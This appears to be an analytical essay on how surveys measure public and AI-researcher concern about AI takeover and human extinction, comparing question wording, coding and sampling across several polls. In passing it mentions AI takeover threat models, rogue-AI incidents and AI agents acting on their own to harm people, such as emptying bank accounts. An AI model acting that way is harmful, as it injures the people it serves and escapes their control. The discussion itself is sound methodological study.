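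Pew asked for a single "main reason", but Kennedy and colleagues allowed several codes per answer. About 80% of respondents gave a usable answer, and judging from the percentages for Pew's broad categories, those answers received about 1.4 codes each on average. Anthropic's interviewees averaged 2.3 concerns each. Anthropic is therefore much more likely than Pew to count someone under takeover if they fear losing their job most and a takeover second.

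Extra space for answers often goes unused. Of the 6,221 people who named any AI issue in the German study, only about a third used the second of the three answer spaces, and a sixth used the third. An interviewer who keeps asking questions probably gets people to say more, but Anthropic's respondents may also have said more because they had volunteered to talk about AI.

When coders can give one person several codes, adding categories can count that person more than once. Anthropic's figures for existential risk and for autonomy and agency sum to 28.6%, but the share who raised at least one could be anywhere from 21.9% to 28.6%, depending on how many raised both. Pew avoids this problem by publishing a combined figure for control. That figure equals the sum of its two parts, so very few people can have received both codes.

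### Which people the percentage describes

Each percentage also depends on which respondents are counted. In the German study, 15.2% of the people who named an AI issue raised an ethical one, but that is 6.3% of everyone surveyed, because most people named no issue. Anthropic's 6.7% for existential risk becomes about 7.5% if people who had no concerns are left out. Civiqs left out people who said AI was not unsafe or who seemed confused. It describes this group as small, so its 8% only slightly overstates the share of everyone who answered.

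The choice matters more in the Pew Research Center (2025) survey, where 57% of adults saw high risks and 17% of that group mentioned control. That is about 10% of all adults (0.17 × 0.57).

The 10% figure is right only if nobody else would have mentioned control. The 26% of adults who rated the risks as medium and the 11% who weren't sure had no chance to mention it. If everyone else had raised control as often as the people who rated the risks as high, the share of all adults would be 17%. The true share is probably closer to 10%, because people who expect to lose control of AI will tend to rate its risks as high. But someone who considers a takeover disastrous but very unlikely could reasonably have answered "medium". For takeover alone, the same reasoning gives a range of 5% to 9%.

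The percentages also depend on whether people without a usable answer are counted. Pew included the 16% of respondents who gave no answer and the 4% whose answers were unclear. Without them, the share who raised control rises from 17% to 21%, and the share who mentioned takeover from 9% to 11%. Leaving out people who gave no answer makes sense if they had similar worries to everyone else but didn't bother to type them. If nothing specific came to mind, they belong in the total, because a survey of what people bring up unprompted should include those who bring up nothing.

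A headline based on Pew's answers could accurately report either that 5% of American adults mentioned an AI takeover or that 21% of those who explained why they see high risks were worried about control.

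## What AI researchers say worries them most

AI researchers seldom name extinction as their greatest worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when thousands of them were asked an open question, 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, a single-digit share like those among the public. Yet when another large survey used a closed question, asking for a probability between 0% and 100%, at least half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparable at 5% or more. Both results can be right, because a researcher can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about another risk.

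### One worry each

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London took their sample from arXiv, an online repository of research papers. They emailed 99,516 people who had written papers there on AI and related subjects between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. About 7.6% of those invited started it, and 4,260 people gave usable responses. Most (77%) worked in universities or research organisations. Some were scientists in other fields who applied AI, or social scientists who studied it.

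The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team tried sorting the answers with software but found the results unhelpful, so they read the answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The paper gives no measure of how well the coders agreed.

Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came 16th, with about 126 answers. Researchers also raised worries that the public seldom mentions, such as people misunderstanding what AI is (5.4%) and hype (5.1%).

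In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the survey's main coder, describes the work. Few of the people who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant, so the misuse categories may include some fears of mass death, as Anthropic's may. Fears of a takeover could also be overcounted. One person whose answer was coded as malicious use mentioned Skynet and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, only to say that such machines were not the worry. A program searching for those names could have counted the answer as fear of a takeover.

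### Adding up the related categories

The existential risk category covers fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm". Four other categories contain answers that might have been counted as existential risk under a broader definition.

| Category | Share of answers | From an example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
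| Alignment and control | 4.0% | "without knowing that is aligned with our interests" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% | "we are not ready in terms of safety" |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" |
| **Sum** | **12.0%** | |

Because some answers had several codes, the 12% is an upper limit, and in theory the true share could be as low as 4%. The paper's four categories for how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) sum to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them. With the same degree of overlap, the true share would be about 11%. It may well be lower, since someone who writes about extinction is quite likely to mention control as well.

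Some of these answers don't belong in the total. Calling AGI "the most interesting one," for example, hardly expresses a fear. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) But the total also leaves out the 1.9% who worried about AI making decisions without human oversight, which some coders would count as loss of control.

At 12%, this group would rank first, ahead of malicious use, but only because the other categories are counted separately. Misinformation, manipulation and the difficulty of telling AI content from human content add up to 11.4%. So on a generous count, researchers worry about advanced or uncontrolled AI about as often as deception, and about half as often as how people use AI.

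Of the researchers surveyed, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 5% of those who agreed worried about "existential risk/alignment", compared with 1% of those who disagreed. It isn't clear whether these figures cover existential risk and alignment together or each one separately. The second reading fits the totals better, because under the first, the undecided quarter would have to name these dangers about as often as those who think AGI is inevitable, or more often.

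Researchers who doubted that AGI is inevitable were much more likely to name hype as their worry (10%, compared with 2%). That makes sense, since people who think AGI may never arrive have less reason to fear it and are more likely to be annoyed by talk of it. But even among those who thought it inevitable, at least about nine in ten named something other than existential risk or alignment.

### Researchers asked for a probability

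*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known closed-question survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, the team invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. The survey is one of a series led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI.

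Nearly all the researchers answered two questions that mentioned extinction. For the first, they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and 38% of researchers gave it at least 10%.

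Each respondent received one of three versions of the second question, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 51% |
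| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second version should have produced lower numbers than the first, but they were, if anything, slightly higher. The rise in the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference, because people tend to give round numbers and the share answering 10% or above rose by only four points, which could be chance. Still, the lack of a drop suggests that many researchers did not estimate the total risk and then the part due to losing control. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, much as Pew's respondents were more supportive of focusing on "the war on terrorism" than on foreign policy in general.

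### How one researcher can give both answers

The London question asks for a ranking, while the AI Impacts question asks for a probability. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually end humanity, and also sees fake videos spreading before every election. This person may well write "misinformation" when asked for one worry, and would still write "5%" when asked for the probability of extinction.

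Data from AI Impacts, which critics accuse of steering people towards the topic of extinction, also support this explanation. Its survey asked 1,345 of the researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next 30 years. They were most concerned about deception and misuse. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses (73%) and authoritarian rulers using AI to control people (73%). A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh.

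Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern when they described to researchers the argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. More than half said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But the researchers did not generally think work on it was more valuable today than work on other problems in AI.

Suppose the two surveys reached similar people, and everyone who named existential risk in the London survey would also have put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher. Then the open question missed more than nine in ten of the researchers who would give at least 10%, because they named some other worry. Even with the generous 12% count, it missed more than two thirds of them.

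Most of these researchers had not thought much about the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the survey's methods, only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%. Grace uses this to argue that worried enthusiasts did not produce the result. These respondents probably made their estimates on the spot. The researchers' limited attention to the subject also helps explain the London figure, since a danger that has "come up in conversation a few times" is unlikely to be the first thing a person types when asked for their greatest worry.

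In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts closed questions and found similarly mixed views. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger gets too much attention and still want researchers to work on it. Some of the overlap may also come from people's tendency to agree with survey statements. A third of these experts had either never heard of the alignment problem or only heard of it, so some researchers may leave it out of an open answer because they know little about it. The sample is small, though, and only 10% of the people invited took part.

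### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts framed its survey in ways that "undermine the value of its findings". They object that it treats researchers as forecasters with special access to the future, that it comes from an organisation focused on existential risk, and that asking for a probability hides uncertainty and excludes other ways of seeing risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions, arguing that they promote the idea of AI as an existential threat.

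If many sceptics did the same, the survey would exaggerate concern. Grace argues that few could have, because the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. AI Impacts also offered payment, typically $50, to give people without strong opinions a reason to take part. Grace accepts that some researchers stay away because of their views, but thinks they are too few to change the result much.

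Heavy self-selection can produce very different results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the first extinction question, and the median before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to spend an evening on the subject are evidently far more worried than the researchers who answered Grace's survey.

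Grace criticises the London survey in turn for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for AI Impacts. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 4% counts only usable responses and the 15% counts anyone who answered a question. If we count everyone who started either survey, the rates are 7.6% and about 15%. The London team offered no payment and concedes that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. Grace also points out that the team excluded 20% of completed surveys. The team says it kept only those whose respondents had ticked a consent box, which probably explains the exclusions.

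The objection about framing is harder to answer. AI Impacts did ask about other risks, in its 11 scenarios, and its results show plenty of disagreement. But a researcher who had never considered extinction still had to give a number for it, and estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that researchers are more used to numbers, and that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a reasonable argument that the 5% was a sincere answer, but it doesn't show that the number is a reliable forecast.

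Grace also concedes that the AI Impacts questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody can tell how much of the 5% applies to literal extinction. In Grace's experience, researchers also commonly express more concern about other issues. Both points fit the London findings.

### What the 3% corrects

O'Donovan and colleagues round their figure to 3% and call it a corrective to the focus on "long-term, speculative risks" in AI safety. The figure does show that, at least in 2024, most AI researchers did not worry about extinction above all else, contrary to what some people may have gathered from the news. Karanam found the same share in universities and in industry, so the result doesn't depend on the survey's large number of academics.

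The figure can't show that researchers think extinction is unlikely or unimportant, because the question allowed only one worry. The results usually don't distinguish someone who ranked extinction second from someone who ranked it twentieth. Karanam is more cautious than the paper on this point, writing that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

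O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. Their survey gives reason to doubt this, because half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. The survey didn't define AGI, but few people would call a machine that matches human intelligence normal. It seems more likely that many researchers expect extraordinary technology and worry first about what people will do with it.

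Researchers may be concerned about a harm even if few of them mention it in open answers. The survey also let them select any number of possible harms from a list, and the use of data without consent was among their top three. In the open answers, privacy received only 4.0% and training data 1.1%.

Both surveys are also old for this field. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the London team finished its fieldwork before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. AI Impacts collected its answers even earlier. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September, a series of incidents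 and new warnings from researchers had made self-improving AI a central topic of public debate.

The statement can't be compared with the 3.4%, because the signers chose to take part and were agreeing to a prompt. The survey covered in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) is somewhat more comparable. More than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future than the current speed or a faster one. The questions and samples differ, but the change is in the direction one would expect after such a year, and the share who would name loss of control or extinction as their greatest worry has probably risen too.

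## How often people name AI as a cause of human extinction

When asked in surveys what could cause human extinction, between 7% and 34% of people name AI, depending on the year, the country and how the researchers recruit people and count their answers. Most of these figures are higher than the share who bring up takeover or existential risk when asked what worries them about AI. The answers are also easier to code. The question already mentions extinction, so coders only have to check whether an answer names AI, not decide whether "it will take over" means that everyone dies.

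### Five American surveys

The longest series comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which has asked Americans its question five times since December 2022. It recruits participants through Prolific, as Li and colleagues did, and accepts only adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English. It counts the answers "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

Any such rule will misclassify a few answers. Someone who wrote "computers" may have been thinking of a cyberattack, and someone who wrote "technology" may have meant AI. The rule also doesn't separate answers by what AI does in the catastrophe, so a person who fears that generals will let AI control nuclear weapons would count the same as one who expects machines to rebel.

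| Survey | Named AI | Change in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 1 to 10 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | −3 to 8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 3 to 15 |
| 2026 | 34% | +10 | 3 to 17 |

The last column allows for sampling error. Two samples of 300 people will usually give somewhat different results even if nobody has changed their mind, simply because they contain different people. For the rise from 24% to 34%, the standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance differences, is

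$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{300} + \frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{300}} \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 7 points, on either side of the observed rise, so it runs from about 3 to 17 points. The table assumes 300 people per survey, except in April 2023, when the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports 350.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole of the latest rise, but the size of the rise is very uncertain. An increase of 3 points would be small, while an increase of 17 would mean that the share had grown by 70% in less than a year. The change over the whole series is much clearer, at 27 points, give or take about 6. The rise from 12% to 15% is the only step that chance alone could easily explain.

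The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that the share is now growing faster than in the previous two years. Between April 2024 and December 2025, it rose by a little under half a percentage point a month. The latest survey followed what the Observatory calls the "rogue AI summer". If that survey took place six to ten months after the December one, the share rose by 1 to 1.7 points a month between the two.

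The apparent sharp acceleration is within the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two rates, after allowing for the fact that both depend on the December survey. If that sample happened to come out a few points too low, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast.

The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and the summer's widely reported incidents may have caused the latest rise. The timing fits, as it did in April 2023, when the share had risen after the release of ChatGPT and at least 80% of participants knew of the chatbot. But five surveys are too few to separate the effect of one event from the effects of everything else that happened between surveys.

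### Careless answers and unusual samples

A margin of error accounts only for chance in who ends up in the sample. The Observatory warns that some participants don't take all the questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other. Its author does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself and trusts the increase more.

That is reasonable if carelessness stays constant, because it would then distort every survey similarly. But it may have changed, because far more people could have pasted the question into a chatbot in 2026 than in December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few days or weeks old. A chatbot would probably have given them a list that includes AI.

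People on Prolific also chose to join it. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, which covers the first survey, warned that Prolific users are more liberal and better educated than other Americans, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

This could raise or lower the results. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll in which 1,128 Americans picked causes of extinction from a list, 12% of Democrats chose AI, compared with 18% of Republicans. A sample with too many Democrats might therefore lower the figure slightly. Among adults under 30, 21% chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over, so a sample with too many young people would exaggerate the share.

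### A larger survey in Britain

Researchers can correct for imbalances like these by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Elsey and Moss (2024) did this in *British public perception of existential risks*, which reports a survey by Rethink Priorities, a think tank. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. They also recruited through Prolific, but weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in that year's general election. People learned the subject only after entering the survey, so those with a special interest in extinction had no particular reason to sign up.

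Nine percent of respondents named AI as a cause of human extinction, close to the 10% who named natural disasters such as earthquakes and storms. Many more named climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). The figure for weapons of mass destruction rises to 75% if it includes people who wrote about war in general.

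A language model, GPT-4o-mini, first assigned every distinct answer to one of 20 categories and rated how well it fitted. The model then reviewed each answer alongside the chosen category and its definition, and judged whether the choice was right. A person checked the results and corrected them where necessary. Sorting the answers by category and by how well they seemed to fit put the doubtful ones together, which made the work much faster than coding from scratch.

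Elsey and Moss thought the model's coding was very good, but they hadn't formally tested it and considered the manual check necessary. That check matters most for a rare category like AI. Their definition covered robots and AI but didn't mention computers, so it may have been slightly stricter than the Observatory's.

The 9% is lower than the Observatory's figure for Americans from a few months earlier (15%), and nationality doesn't seem to be the only reason. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a list compiled by a group that campaigns to pause AI development, gives an Observatory figure of 19% for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, apparently from the same year. If the Observatory questioned about 300 people in Britain, chance can't easily explain a result twice as high as Elsey and Moss's, so the difference must come from how the two organisations recruited people, weighted the answers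 or counted them.

So the share of people who name AI depends heavily on how the survey is done, and the Observatory's latest survey doesn't show that a third of all Americans would name it. Comparing two surveys by the same organisation is more reliable, as long as the method stays the same.

### Picking causes from a list

YouGov asks a closed version of the question in Britain. In YouGov (2022), people could choose up to three causes of human extinction that they considered most likely from a list of ten, which included nuclear war, robots or artificial intelligence, an alien invasion and the bees dying out. The share who picked AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in early 2022. By 2023 it had reached 17%, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023).

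The table compares that result with the open answers collected a year later.

| Cause | In people's own words, 2024 (Elsey and Moss) | Picked from a list, 2023 (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war | 42% (includes other weapons of mass destruction) | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids | 25% (includes other cosmic events) | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Part of the difference comes from the number of causes each person gave. In the open survey, 1,302 of the 1,452 people gave exactly three, while people who saw YouGov's list picked about two on average. Fewer answers per person should lower every percentage in the YouGov column. The figures for climate change, pandemics and asteroids are lower, but the figure for AI is almost twice as high. AI made up about 3% of all the causes people wrote down in the open survey and about 8% of all those people picked from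 YouGov's list.

Nuclear war was also higher on the list, but probably for another reason. Many people in the open survey wrote only "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. YouGov's list had no such option, so those people would probably have ticked nuclear war.

The YouGov survey also differed in using YouGov's own panel, setting no 100-year limit and asking its question in 2023. Less worried or less diligent panel members would have lowered the figure for AI along with the others. News coverage is a better alternative explanation. YouGov published its results about a week after the Center for AI Safety released a widely reported statement, signed by leading figures in the field, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. People may have had AI on their minds then and forgotten about it by the following summer. However, the Observatory's American surveys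 show no such decline between April 2023 and April 2024.

The list therefore probably raised the share of people naming AI in Britain, although the comparison can't show by how much. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly.

In the United States, by contrast, an open question produced a higher figure for AI than a list did. In August 2025, 16% of Americans picked AI from YouGov's list, and four months later 24% named it in answer to the Observatory's open question. But YouGov's respondents picked only about two causes each, while the Observatory asked for three. If everyone in the Observatory's survey gave three, AI made up about 8% of the causes in each survey.

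Once we allow for the number of answers, the list made no visible difference in the United States. Perhaps people on Prolific think of AI more readily than other Americans do, which would hide any effect of the list. To find out, a researcher would have to draw people from one pool and randomly assign them to the open or the closed version, as Schuman and Presser did with their questions about jobs and children.

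### Only three spaces

A YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans in April 2023 suggests that many people who fear extinction by AI would leave it out if they could name only three causes. YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction one at a time, so people didn't have to choose between them. About two thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share were concerned about a world war. The figures were 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change and 46% for AI.

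The percentages for the nine causes add up to 418%, so the average American was concerned about roughly four of them. Since 17% weren't concerned about any, the rest were concerned about five on average. AI ranked fifth, so a person whose concerns followed the national order and who had only three spaces to fill would list nuclear weapons, world war and a pandemic, and leave AI out even if it concerned them too.

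Two other surveys from the same month limited how many causes people could give. The Observatory asked for three, and 12% of people named AI. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans to choose the single most likely cause, and only about 4% chose AI. The questions behind the 4%, 12% and 46% figures also differ in other ways, so the figures are not competing estimates of the same thing. Being somewhat concerned about a danger is a much lower bar than considering it one of the most likely causes of human extinction, and only the Observatory's question was open-ended.

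The limit also affects comparisons between groups. In Britain, supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI, which surprised Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about AI. They suggest that this pattern may be because Reform voters were much less likely to name climate change, which left many of them room to name a less obvious cause.

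The American list shows a similar pattern. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. This may help explain why the share choosing AI was six points higher among Republicans, although that difference could also be due to chance. To find out whether Reform voters really consider AI more dangerous, Elsey and Moss propose asking people to rate each risk separately.

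A question that limits how many answers people can give may miss a belief they report when asked about it directly. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, described by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. These figures don't show that the other voters don't care, as the title claims, since a voter who ranks AI third, after the cost of living and health care, may care about it a great deal.

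Asking for exactly three causes can also make the figure for AI too high, if people who can think of only two take the third from a film. In YouGov's polls, where people could stop whenever they liked, they gave about two causes on average, so the third answer may often be there only to complete the list. The Observatory asks people to put the most probable event first, so it could check how many of those who name AI do so only in third place.

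### Who counts as aware

The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* classes people who name AI as "aware" of existential risk from AI and everyone else as "unaware". One reader objected that some people know about the risk but consider other causes of extinction more likely. The reader added that two people who both put AI in their top three can disagree enormously about how likely it is to kill everyone.

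The Observatory's author agreed with both points but doubted that they made much difference, arguing that most people consider extinction almost absurd and that very few have three other serious concerns about it. YouGov's nine separate ratings are evidence against this, because the average person had about three or more concerns besides AI, though many of them may have been mild. Another reader thought that if a quarter of the public put AI in their top three, the work of making people aware was nearly done. That view has some merit, since naming AI as a leading cause of extinction takes more than having heard that it could be one.

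The Observatory's first study also shows how easily the answers change. In December 2022, its American and Dutch participants listed causes of extinction, read or watched one news item about the danger of AI, and then listed causes again. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% added AI to their list or ranked it higher the second time. Some had presumably never heard the argument. Others probably knew it and had just been reminded, or guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Those who added AI would all have counted as unaware of the risk if they had been asked only once.

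The study also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next century. The average answer before the news item was 13.5%, even though only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch had named AI as a cause. The Observatory argues against trusting such numbers, because many people will give one, sometimes a high one, without seeing AI as an existential risk. Still, at least some of the people classed as unaware may have considered extinction by AI quite possible once the question mentioned it.

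Calling people who name AI "aware" can also suggest too much, because naming a cause when asked doesn't mean they expect it to happen. In YouGov's January 2022 poll, 23% of Britons said that humans would never die out, but only 14% answered "don't know" when asked for the most likely causes of extinction. So at least 9% must have picked a cause even though they thought extinction would never happen.

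The share of people who name AI can also rise without more people expecting extinction. YouGov found that the share of Britons who picked AI rose from 7% to 17% between early 2022 and 2023, while the share who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed at around 10%. The same could be true of the Americans in the Observatory's surveys.

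## How many people agree that AI could end humanity

Pollsters can report that anywhere from a sixth to three quarters of Americans think AI could end humanity. Most of that range comes from how strongly the question describes the danger and how firm an answer has to be to count. Opinion has changed since 2023, but by much less than the range between these figures.

Several of the highest figures date from September 2026, when a researcher left Anthropic over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance of such an event in the next decade at more than 10%.

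Many people had therefore heard about extinction shortly before pollsters asked them about it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. But general opinion of AI barely changed. The share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, which is within the margin of error. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Fear of extinction may have risen more than these broader concerns.

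### Levels of concern

Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% of adults who were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Someone can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat and still think humanity will almost certainly survive.

Since April 2023, YouGov has used stronger wording, asking how concerned people are, "if at all", that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines results from two polls by YouGov (2023), a report by the marketing website MarketingProfs on YouGov's 2024 data, and a later article by YouGov. A dash means these sources don't give the figure.

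| Survey | American adults | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | – | 16% | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered most of that by June 2025. The fall was too large to put down to chance with samples of this size. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, which ask Americans to name causes of extinction, show no such dip. The samples differ, but prompted concern and unprompted mentions evidently don't always rise and fall together.

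In the 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents. So the concern doesn't come mainly from people who say they know little about AI.

The national figures also don't show that concern has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If about a quarter of adults are liberals and moderates haven't changed their minds, this would have raised the national figure by about five points, to around 50%.

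That is still well below Quinnipiac's 73%. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the September warnings and some to the milder wording. How undecided people are counted also matters. In April 2023, 13% of YouGov's respondents did not place themselves on the scale of concern, and leaving them out would raise the concerned share from 46% to about 53%. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer.

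A commenter in the forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* objected that YouGov's wording is ambiguous and probably biases the results. Some people will consider how likely they think extinction is. Others may answer as if YouGov had asked how bad it would be, and almost everyone would find the end of the human race concerning.

In March 2026, 41% of people surveyed by YouGov were very or somewhat concerned about "a technology" causing the end of the human race. That group should include everyone who fears extinction from AI or nuclear weapons, yet it was slightly smaller than the 43% who had been concerned about AI alone nine months earlier. Opinion may have shifted in between, or people may have been more concerned about the specific danger than the general one, as in Pew's experiment on foreign policy. In the March survey, 84% were concerned about technology's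 effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

Other questions are about a milder outcome than extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Such harm would include an AI agent emptying someone's bank account.

### Degrees of risk

From 13 to 15 September 2026, the polling company Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. Politico published the results, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes them. Of those surveyed, 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Together these groups make up 63%, which press reports described as "about two-thirds".

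Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The title overstates the answers, because people who called the risk moderate didn't say they were terrified.

A pollster could get a higher figure by counting everyone who saw any risk, since even people who think the risk is very small accept that AI could destroy humanity. This would raise the share above 63%, and to almost 85% if nearly all of the 22% chose "very small" over "none".

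The 17% is hard to interpret because both reports describe the question as being about what AI "could" do. A respondent might be almost certain that AI will be powerful enough to destroy humanity without expecting it to do so.

The 26% who answered "moderate" are also hard to interpret. Some presumably judged the risk to be moderate, but others may have picked a middle option because they had no firm view. If half of the 26% did so, only about 50% of Americans actually judged the risk to be at least moderate.

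Whether the poll shows a political divide also depends on the cut-off. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk of AI ending humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. But the two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain.

Some respondents may have been repeating a warning they had just heard from people they trusted. About half of all respondents thought AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity meant it, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing.

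### Likelihoods and probabilities

Fewer people agree when pollsters ask whether extinction is likely. In the poll of voters from May and June 2026 that Jain describes, 27% said it was. In the Politico poll three months later, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. The warnings in between may explain some of that difference, but people can also call a risk significant without thinking it likely, as they might with a 5% chance that a plane will crash.

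On 14 April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 years and within 50 years, offering verbal answers such as "not at all likely". In a later summary, it said that about 66% of Americans thought this outcome not at all likely.

On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults recruited through Prolific to give the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100. It adjusted the results to match the adult population. Only 13% said there was no chance. The most common answer was around 1%, but half of the population would give about 15% or more, and the mean was 26%.

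The June question covered a longer period, which should produce higher answers. Even so, it would be odd if two thirds of a population thought something was not at all likely within the next few decades while half thought it had at least a 15% chance of happening by 2100. Some people probably consider a 10% or 15% chance "not at all likely", and others may have little sense of what percentages mean. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may not fully understand what their numbers imply, and expects the answers to depend heavily on how the question is asked.

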